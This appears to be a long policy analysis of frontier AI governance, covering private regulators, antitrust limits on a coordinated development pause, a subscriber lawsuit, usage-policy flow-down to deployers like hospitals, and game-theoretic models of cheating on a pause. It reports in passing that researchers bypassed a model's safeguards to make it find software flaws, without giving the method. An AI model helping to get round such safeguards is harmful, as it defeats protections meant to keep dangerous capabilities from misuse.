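Suppose developer A expects to pay $40 million a year to people harmed by customers who misuse its model, and could halve this by spending $10 million on safeguards. Under ordinary law, A buys the safeguards and pays $30 million in total, including $20 million in remaining claims. If joining a private regulator protects A from all these claims, A will join as long as meeting the regulator's standard costs less than $30 million. The regulator can therefore demand up to three times as much spending on safety as A would choose alone. But once A is protected, it no longer saves money by buying the original safeguards.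 If the regulator demands only $5 million of precautions, the public is worse off than before, and victims also lose their claims.

### Capture and public accountability

Competition between regulators makes lax standards more likely, just as competition for clients can make auditors lenient. If one regulator requires $25 million of precautions and another requires $5 million for the same legal protection, the first will lose its customers unless it relaxes its standard. Developers could capture such a system by choosing the most lenient regulator.

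Ball replies that the government oversees the private regulators and that the scheme would include safeguards against a race to the bottom. A natural safeguard is to withdraw a lax regulator's licence, along with the legal protection of every developer it has certified. Developer A would then hesitate to join a regulator with a reputation for leniency, since it could lose its protection because of how that regulator treated E. The statute could also set a minimum standard for all regulators. Both safeguards need officials who can tell a lax regulator from an efficient one, which takes much of the expertise that the government was supposed to lack. Supervising a few regulators is still easier than examining every model.

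Joining is optional, and a developer that expects few lawsuits gains little from it. If E expects only $2 million a year in claims, it will stay out of any scheme that costs more, however dangerous its models are. Supporters can answer that E remains fully liable under ordinary law, but that may not be enough for rare catastrophes, because a small company cannot pay for damage worth many times its assets and so has little reason to insure against it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a version without this gap. Governments would set the outcomes that private regulators must achieve and require companies to buy the services of one of these regulators.

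Another objection is that private regulators would make decisions for the public without answering to it. Voters cannot remove the regulators' directors, and public-records laws generally do not cover these bodies. The people most affected by a lax standard may never have heard of the body that wrote it. Sacks's complaint about replacing liability with official approval applies here too, since a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can force a developer to explain itself. The defence is that a legislature creates the scheme and can end it, and that today's alternative is mostly companies supervising themselves. This defence is fair when private regulators are compared with the September accord, but weaker when they are compared with a public agency.

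The government could write much of the accountability into the licence. It could require each private regulator to publish its standards, inspection results and reasons for certifying a developer, and to take public comments before changing a rule, as FINRA does through the SEC. It could let injured people challenge a certificate in court. The statute could also withhold protection from a developer that misled its regulator or ignored a known danger, so victims could still sue over the worst conduct. Each of these terms makes joining less attractive to A, which is free to stay outside, so a legislature that wants all of them may have to make membership compulsory, as Congress did for brokers in 1983.

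## Whether competition law lets rival developers agree

Developers A to E compete for the same customers, so any promise they make to one another is an agreement among rivals. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", with no exception for agreements made with good motives.

Read literally, Section 1 would forbid most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. An agreement between two developers to share the cost of a testing laboratory would probably pass. But a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal *per se* (in themselves). Once a plaintiff proves that rivals fixed a price, the court does not consider their reasons. The Justice Department can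 also prosecute price-fixing as a crime. The choice between these two methods often decides the case, because plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason.

### Why a delay resembles an output limit

Agreements among rivals to limit output are normally illegal per se. If oil producers agree to pump less, the price rises just as it would if they had agreed to raise it. Suppose A to E would each have released a new model in March but agree to wait until June. For three months customers have fewer models to choose from, B cannot win A's customers by releasing first, and nobody has to cut the price of an old model to compete with a new one. Customers lose just as much if the developers wanted safety as if they wanted profit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) counts agreements to limit product development among these output limits, and warns that a court could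 therefore condemn a joint pause without considering its justification.

The resemblance is imperfect, since the developers could still sell as much access to their old models as customers wanted. But American officials have challenged agreements to hold back a technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the claim.

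Felstead relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that output limits among rivals are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. Yet the Court did not apply the per se rule, reasoning that colleges have to agree on some things, such as the rules of the game, or there would be no league to televise. It therefore considered the NCAA's reasons for the limit, found them inadequate and struck the limit down.

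A to E could argue that they too need some agreements to offer a product that customers trust. The argument is fairly strong for common tests, because a hospital can hardly compare two models tested in different ways. It is weak for a pause, because A, unlike a college football team that needs opponents, can sell a model without any help from B.

### Whether safety is a defence

The developers' best reason for a pause is safety, and the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for a job on price. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap and dangerous work. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it held that Congress had chosen competition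 and that rivals cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

That is uncomfortably close to the employees' statement in July, which blamed competitive pressure. But the engineers' ban covered every job, however safe, and had no end date, whereas a pause after a failed test would cover only models with a dangerous ability and would last until the developers had dealt with it. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards such a pause because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers.

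The last point may also count against the developers. Under the rule of reason, courts mainly look for benefits to competition and to the buyers in the market. Suppose a three-month delay deprives customers of better service worth $300 million, but spares them $200 million of expected harm and spares everybody else $900 million. The delay is worth $800 million to society, but a court that counts only the customers sees a loss of $100 million. Harm to outsiders is the strongest reason to give a decision to the council, and American antitrust law is least suited to weighing that kind of harm.

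### From separate pauses to a formal pact

Felstead ranks the versions of coordinated pausing by legal risk. The risk is lowest when each developer decides for itself, even under public pressure, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research is one such decision. B could read about the wait and copy it, since a company may lawfully follow a rival's public example.

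The risk is higher if each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. B's failed test would still keep C's product off the market, though Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible than a pact. Keeping the contracts separate doesn't help much either. The retailer Toys "R" Us made separate deals with toy makers such as Mattel and Hasbro to limit what they sold to its discount rivals. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had also agreed with one another, because each had wanted assurance that its competitors would go along. A to E would want the same assurance from their auditor.

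A formal pact carries the most risk, because a court could treat the developers' promises as a plain output limit.

Felstead mainly argues that developers cannot easily avoid this problem by changing the design of their agreement. A pause works better if members commit themselves, notify each other of failed tests, verify compliance and punish defectors, but all of these terms are also evidence that an agreement exists. If A to E sign a pact, they are unlikely to deny that they agreed, so the extra evidence makes little difference. The evidence matters more in looser arrangements, where the developers' best defence is that each acted alone. A single developer can adopt a version of most of these terms on its own.

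| Term | What A can do alone | What points to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Publish the test result at which A will stop | All five stop when any one fails |
| Notice | Publish its failed tests for everyone to read | Tell only B to E, as the agreement requires |
| Verification | Admit evaluators and let them publish what they find | Give B to E a right to have A inspected |
| Penalty | Have its own board dismiss managers who break the policy | Let the council fine or expel A |

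If all five did everything in the middle column, they would have much of the information that a pact provides. But A would still have no promise that B will stop when it does, and may be unwilling to stop without one. Felstead is therefore right about mutual commitment, which is essential to both a joint pause and an illegal agreement, but less right about notice and verification. Developers have to be careful even with public statements. If one says "We will stop if our rivals do" and a rival replies "so will we", the exchange can look like an offer and an acceptance.

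Precise terms can also help the developers if a court applies the rule of reason. Measurements of the danger, an outside auditor and a fixed end date are all evidence that the restraint goes no further than it has to. A vague understanding to slow down is harder to prove but also harder to defend. Precise terms don't help under the per se rule, so the developers' lawyers have to guess which rule a court will apply before deciding how much to write down.

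### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1. The subscribers ask for an order ending the alleged agreement and for treble damages (three times their loss), the normal award in private antitrust cases.

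Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the approving replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis that day as acceptances. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies only on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. It also does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, lists further evidence: the employees' statement in July, an alleged working group of company representatives that had met regularly since then, and a comment by Altman that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The complaint also cites OpenAI's confirmation in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

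The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement that certain safety talks would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. The complaint presents the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This argument is clever but not very strong. A company may ask for permission precisely because it has not yet agreed to anything, and antitrust law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government to change the law. The plaintiffs themselves do not object to such requests. According to Huamani, they also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to "collective restraint".

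To get past the first stage, a complaint has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" expresses agreement with an opinion but does not commit him to delay any particular model, and Hassabis said on the same day that the details still needed work. The working group poses a greater legal risk to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can demand records of what the group's members discussed, and a conversation about release dates would be much worse for the companies than one about test methods. The case against SpaceXAI looks the weakest because OpenAI did not name it as a partner in that work.

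The claimed harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for steady improvements, so if the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, the same monthly fee buys less. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge. Suppose an improvement worth $2 a month to each subscriber arrives three months late. Each loses $6, so 10 million subscribers lose $60 million, which a court would triple to $180 million.

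The plaintiffs would have to prove how quickly the models would have improved without an agreement, which nobody can observe. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product on sale, since development takes months. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives, but that argument supports their request for a court order better than their claim for damages.

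When Levine updated his account on 3 October, the four companies had received the complaint but not answered it, and the court had not certified the class. Their answers were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

### Waiver, guidance or statute

Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but thought the work could begin without an exemption or a new law. Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different kinds of cooperation. Developers can compare test methods or publish incident reports today at modest legal risk, but agreeing to a common limit on the pace of development is risky. Even Amodei's waiver might not be enough for such a limit, since it would let developers discuss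 one without necessarily letting them adopt it.

The request found little support in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his personal opinion that the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate behind that barrier. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei requested in his essay. However, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense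 bill*, reports that senators had at one stage earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

Critics of the large technology companies are also wary of an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse. They propose properly structured safety talks instead, until Washington provides some leadership. Ferguson's argument explains why an exemption worries people even if the companies are sincere. Executives who meet to discuss dangerous models can also discuss prices and release dates.

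Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many of them welcomed guidance from the agencies. Several thought the rule of reason already makes it possible to distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. One recalled a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may forbid weighing lost competition against safety, and that agencies have no expertise in weighing the two. If so, guidance can protect common tests and incident reports, which hardly reduce competition, but it can do little to protect a pause.

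The forms of relief also differ in whom they bind.

| Measure | What it changes | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Developers learn which agreements the federal agencies would probably leave alone | States and customers, and in principle the agencies |
| Review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge one particular plan | States and customers, and the Department if it changes its mind |
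| Waiver from an agency | The agency promises not to sue over certain talks | States and customers |
| Exemption by statute | Federal antitrust law no longer covers the conduct that the statute describes | Anyone, over conduct outside that description; plaintiffs under state law, unless Congress overrides it |
| Statutory duty to pause | Developers stop because the law requires it, so they need no agreement | Anyone, over further promises that the developers make to one another |

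The Buist plaintiffs could have brought their case despite any of the first three measures. Felstead stresses that state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and that a company's lawyers may advise against a pause just to avoid years of litigation. Guidance is still worth having because officials can issue it quickly and revise it easily. In 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Felstead wants any new version to explain when the rule of reason would apply to an arrangement to pause. Judges often find such guidelines persuasive, though they can ignore them.

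The September accord with President Trump would not protect its signatories if their regular meetings on safety standards turned into an agreement about the pace of development. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that such approval gave them no immunity, because only Congress could authorise an exception.

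Congress has already authorised one exception that might apply. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under voluntary agreements that the government has approved as necessary for national defence. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The government has to supervise the meetings, which addresses part of Ferguson's worry, but the administration would first have to find that a slowdown helps national defence. An administration that wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China is unlikely to do so.

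Felstead considers a statutory duty to pause the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone. Such a duty is also the least likely solution in the near term. A law requiring developers to join a standards body, like the one Congress passed for brokers, would help if a public agency also approved the body's rules.

### European law

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for agreements that affect the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

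Article 101 also has a written exception, which Section 1 lacks. Rivals may restrict competition if their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. The Commission applied an earlier version of this exception in 1999, when it let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models. It counted both lower electricity bills for buyers and cleaner air for the public as benefits.

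That is a better precedent for A to E than any of the American cases, because the manufacturers had agreed to keep products off the market and the Commission gave weight to benefits for people who had not bought them. Under the Commission's more cautious 2023 guidelines, wider benefits count only if the buyers belong to the group that gains, and gain enough to make up for what they lose. The five developers could argue that an escaped agent or an engineered pathogen threatens their subscribers along with everyone else. But they would have to prove the benefit themselves and show that no measure milder than a joint pause would have achieved it.

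## How obligations reach the companies that deploy the models

The hospital that uses A's model never signed the agreement among developers A to E. If the council decides that a clinician must review medical advice from AI, the hospital can ignore the decision, and the council cannot sue it. But A can write the rule into its contract with the hospital, and the council can penalise A for leaving it out.

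This makes A responsible for enforcing the rule on a customer, even though A would lose fees by suspending that customer. Those fees might go to B, so A is more likely to enforce the rule if B's contracts also contain it.

### Flow-down clauses and usage policies

A *flow-down clause* is a contract term that requires a customer to take on duties the supplier has accepted. Builders have long used such clauses to pass a client's safety rules to subcontractors. AI developers use similar clauses to pass on their own rules. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, require business customers to tell their staff that Anthropic's usage policy applies to them.

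Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November 2026, also covers the end users of products that other companies build on its Claude models. It treats diagnosis, changes of treatment and priority on a waiting list as high-risk. For these uses, a qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation "must meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. Summarising records for internal use is exempt, so the hospital's doctors could keep using their program as they do now.

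OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include medicine. The clause does not specify how thorough the review must be or who may carry it out. A separate clause requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives people tailored advice that needs a licence.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks their rules, though OpenAI offers an appeal. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a customer because of a breach by any of the customer's users, so a hospital could lose access because of one careless doctor. According to ConductAtlas, the customer bears the resulting losses.

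Developers can detect some breaches much better than others. A developer can scan requests for signs that someone is building a weapon, but it cannot see whether a doctor read a recommendation before acting on it. Monitoring also requires keeping records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A hospital may not want a supplier to hold patient records for that long.

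A review clause can also benefit a developer that never checks whether customers comply. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes similar terms as a way for developers to shift liability to users. The council should therefore ask A both what its contracts contain and how often it has investigated or suspended customers.

### Access, purchasing, insurance and law

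Most customers use a frontier model by sending requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, without ever holding a copy of the model, so A can stop serving the hospital within minutes. This gives A more power over the hospital than the threat of a lawsuit would.

If the hospital buys access through a cloud company, A may still have a direct contract with the hospital. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers of Google's cloud, for example, were an agreement between the customer and Anthropic. But A may need the cloud company's help to switch a model off, so A's contract with that company should cover a halt ordered by the council.

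Large buyers can impose duties on developers through procurement rules. If a national health service bought only models with the council's certificate, even a developer outside the council would have to meet the council's standards to win that business. But buyers can also press developers to remove limits. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March the Pentagon also barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts, and Anthropic went to court over that decision. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now allow special terms for some government work, so the most powerful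 customers may face the fewest standard restrictions.

An insurer can make its cover conditional on the hospital's precautions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so they could sell separate cover for it on stricter terms. Developers similarly promise to pay certain claims against their customers. OpenAI makes this promise for copyright claims in its *Service Terms*, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the safety features that OpenAI provided. This gives the hospital a reason to keep the features on even if nobody checks.

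Only the law binds the hospital without its consent. The routes also differ in who is likely to notice a breach.

| Route | Who can notice a breach | What they can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause or usage policy | The developer, from requests and answers | The contract |
| Hosted access | The developer or the cloud company | The model, within minutes |
| Procurement rule | The buyer and its auditors | The purchase, or a hospital's funding |
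| Insurance | The insurer, often only after a claim | Payment of the claim, or future cover |
| Law | Inspectors, staff and patients | Permission to use the system |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government decision reached every customer of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within hours. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

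At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to end access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A hospital in Ohio with only American doctors would still have lost Fable 5. Anthropic's older models kept working.

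Anthropic obeyed but objected that a narrow weakness should not be enough to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and somewhat later through the cloud companies. Its new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

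Customers could do little about this. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and the customer bears the loss in that case too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have made the withdrawal much narrower.

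A halt ordered by the council would reach customers in the same way. The council should therefore define a halt by something A can check, such as the model's version or a type of request. If A cannot tell which users a halt covers, it will have to cut off all of them.

### Where these routes end

The more companies stand between A and the hospital, the less A knows about how the hospital uses its model. For example, a consulting firm might build the hospital's program and another company might sell it. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that let others use its models directly, but not for every application that includes a model. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. If a reseller breaks this rule, A may see one ordinary account and not know that a hospital is using the model through it.

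Intermediaries' copies of the terms can also go out of date. The data company Databricks hosts a 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in its documentation, and Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, hosts an older version of Anthropic's acceptable use policy (*AUP*). A customer that reads only the intermediary's copy may miss a new duty.

Many programs combine several models. Suppose developer A's model extracts test results from a patient's record and developer B's model uses them to suggest a diagnosis. A sees what looks like harmless clerical work, while B sees a list of numbers and cannot tell whether a doctor will check the diagnosis. Only the hospital or its software supplier can see the whole process.

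A customer can also switch suppliers. If A suspends the hospital for skipping reviews, the hospital can move to B, which may not know why A suspended it. The members could share a list of suspended customers, but a joint refusal to serve them would raise problems under competition law and leave a wrongly suspended hospital without a supplier.

A developer loses all control over access once it publishes a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the requests, update the safeguards or switch the model off. A licence can still impose duties, as Meta's does for its Llama models. It includes a usage policy, and anyone who redistributes the models has to include the licence. But Meta has to find out about a breach before it can sue, and some other open models come with almost no restrictions on use.

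Open weights also limit what a halt on a hosted model can achieve. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, so switching off Fable 5 did not take that ability away from anyone who had a copy of Kimi. For open models, the council has to act before the weights are published. After that, only the law and conditions set by buyers and insurers can bind the hospital. The hospital may prefer a downloaded model because nobody can withdraw it overnight.

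### Who should have the last word

If A thinks the hospital is misusing A's model and the hospital disagrees, someone has to decide. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that developers should limit what models can do and deployers should decide whether a particular action goes ahead.

There is a good case for giving the developer more authority. It has tested the model and may know about dangerous abilities that no hospital could discover. It can also act before those abilities spread, and apply one standard to thousands of customers, some of them careless. Wang accepts much of this and would even allow the developer an emergency veto over a catastrophic release.

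But Wang points out that a developer knows little about the circumstances of a particular action. If an AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm, the developer cannot tell whether the client has approved that firm. If the agent changes a setting in a company's payment system, the developer sees the command but does not know what it might break. Wang compares the two kinds of authority on six criteria.

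| Criterion | What it asks | Developer decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the decision-maker bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it distinguish similar actions in different circumstances? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does control still work across several suppliers' systems? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Is there a full record of the action and its approval? | Moderate | Strong |
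| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it see dangerous abilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer does better on five of the six criteria, but the criteria are not equally important in every case. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, seeing the danger early probably matters more than the other five together. Wang's conclusion allows for this. Developers would decide whether to release a model or connect it to dangerous tools, deployers would decide on ordinary actions, and both would have to approve an action that raises both kinds of risk.

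The claim that the deployer bears the consequences is weaker for a hospital than for a company that damages its own payment system. The hospital may have to pay compensation, but the patient suffers the injury. This supports letting the hospital decide rather than A, which knows even less about the patient, but it also supports having someone outside the hospital check its decisions.

Wang's evidence comes mostly from public documents. He compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that all of them give deployers some responsibility and that the EU leans most towards the developer. Most of these frameworks are guidance, however, and guidance written for businesses that use AI will naturally assign them tasks. This doesn't show that the businesses can do those tasks well or that they should be able to overrule a developer. Wang acknowledges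 that documents do not fully reveal how companies decide in practice, and that he may be biased towards Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a system from earlier work that records each action and its approval. That system is designed to provide two of his six criteria, portability and a full record.

### Articles 25 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk AI systems between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Supervision of these uses falls mostly to national authorities.

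Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Wang notes that the deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources for oversight.

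Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the hospital starts using A's general-purpose model to rank emergency patients, it has to manage the risks, prepare the technical documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A must give the hospital the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless A had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A developer that permits medical uses under conditions, as Anthropic does, could hardly rely on that exception.

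These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and a year later for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 26 will not apply to a European hospital's triage system until December 2027. Until then, the hospital depends on its contracts and on existing medical and data-protection law.

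### The hospital faces a halt

Suppose the hospital's summaries come from a model called A-4, and A plans to replace it with A-5 in March. In February A-5 fails a council test, so A has to hold it back. The hospital is hardly affected as long as A-4 keeps running. But A may have planned to retire A-4 on the same day to free its computers for A-5. The council should therefore require members to keep an old model available until its replacement has passed.

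The consequences are more serious if evaluators find a danger in A-4 itself and the council orders A to withdraw it. Suppose doctors read 400 summaries a day and each summary saves 12 minutes. Without the program, the hospital loses 80 hours of doctors' time a day. If A can switch the program to the older A-3, whose summaries take 3 minutes longer to check, the hospital loses only 20 hours. The hospital should test A-3 on its own records in advance, since a program designed around A-4 might leave out a patient's allergies when it runs on another model.

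The hospital also needs to know about the halt before its doctors find that the software has stopped working. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised to email customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. An email to the account holder is too slow for a hospital. A should notify the software supplier and a duty manager at the hospital at the same time, telling them which model is affected and what will replace it.

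The hospital cannot keep A-4 by arguing that its own use is harmless, even if that is true. The danger might be that other customers can use A-4 to break into computer networks, and the hospital cannot judge that risk. The hospital can ask for an exemption, and the council might grant one if A could restrict A-4 to summaries.

### The hospital and A disagree about triage

Suppose the emergency department begins asking A-4 to rank waiting patients by urgency, and a nurse confirms each list. A's monitoring detects the requests, and A warns the hospital that it may be using the model without meaningful review. The hospital replies that the nurse decides.

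A cannot settle this from the requests, but the hospital can check. According to its logs, nurses confirmed 2,000 lists in a month and changed the top patient on only 10. The hospital then asks senior nurses to rank the patients on 200 of those lists without seeing the model's order. They put a different patient first on 24 lists, or 12%. At that rate, the nurses on duty would have changed about 240 of the 2,000 lists. Some of the difference may be reasonable disagreement, but its size strongly suggests that most nurses were simply accepting the model's order.

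The hospital should stop using the model's ranking until it has fixed the review, for example by having nurses make their own list before they see the model's. Rosenbacke and colleagues want hospitals, like developers, to name the person who can stop the use of a system in decisions that affect people's lives. In this hospital, that could be the senior nurse on duty, who could return to ordinary triage at once without asking A or the hospital's management.

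If the hospital refuses, A should block the ranking requests but leave the summaries running, because suspending the whole account would harm patients whose care is not in dispute. The council can require A to have a review clause, investigate warnings and use the narrowest block that works, but it can't usefully help decide which patient a nurse sees first. If A and the hospital still disagree, the health regulator should decide, since it can inspect the emergency department and has no stake in A's fees.

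## Why members keep or break an agreement

Suppose developers A to E have agreed to pause training, and evaluators have confirmed that all five have stopped. E could still start a secret run next month. Without an outside enforcer, the pause will last only if E expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. An agreement that lasts because every member expects this is called *self-enforcing*.

### How quickly the others have to notice

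Economists usually study such agreements as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, perhaps a month, every developer either holds back or races. A developer earns *R* if everyone holds back, *P* if everyone races, and *T* if it races while the others hold back, where *T* > *R* > *P*. If there were only one period, each developer would race. When the game repeats, the others can respond to a breach by racing in every later period, a strategy called the grim trigger.

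Suppose the others take *L* periods to notice, and let *d* be the weight E puts on the next period, like δ in Maggi and Morelli's voting model. If E holds back, it earns *R* in every period, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. If it cheats, it earns *T* for *L* periods and *P* from then on, which is worth

(*T* × (1 − *d*ᴸ) + *P* × *d*ᴸ)/(1 − *d*).

Holding back is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − (*T* − *P*) × *d*ᴸ, or

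*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, the right side is 4/8, or 0.5. E then holds back if *d* is at least 0.50 when detection takes one period, 0.71 for two periods and 0.84 for four. Slow detection gives E more time at the high payoff and delays the punishment.

The condition leaves out A's loss while E cheats, because E does not bear it, but A will consider that loss before signing. Suppose A would earn 0 in a period when it holds back and E races, and A thinks E is as likely to cheat from the start as to keep its word. Even with detection after one period, A then needs a *d* of 0.60 to prefer holding back. The risk of this loss may partly explain why people in laboratory experiments reliably start to cooperate only at a *d* substantially above the grim-trigger threshold, as Breitmoser (2012) notes in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*.

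In experiments, people cooperate much more when they can react quickly to each other. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. When the students could see each other's choice and change their own at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When they could react only eight times a minute, the rate was less than half that, and when each made a single choice, it was close to zero. In further sessions, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the reaction time fell from 30 seconds to one second.

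The students could observe their rival perfectly, but A will never be able to observe E that well. The same mechanism helps cartels. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system that let American airlines watch and match one another's fares in the early 1990s. The Justice Department estimated that this cost passengers up to $2 billion.

### If the race can end

The game described so far never ends, but a race to build advanced AI might stop because one developer gets too far ahead to catch, a government takes over, or there is a disaster. If the race has a 20% chance of stopping in any period, a developer with a *d* of 0.9 puts an effective weight of only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the next one. Detection within two periods is still fast enough (0.72² is 0.52), but detection after four is too slow (0.72⁴ is 0.27). Four periods would have been fast enough if the race were certain to continue (0.9⁴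 is 0.66).

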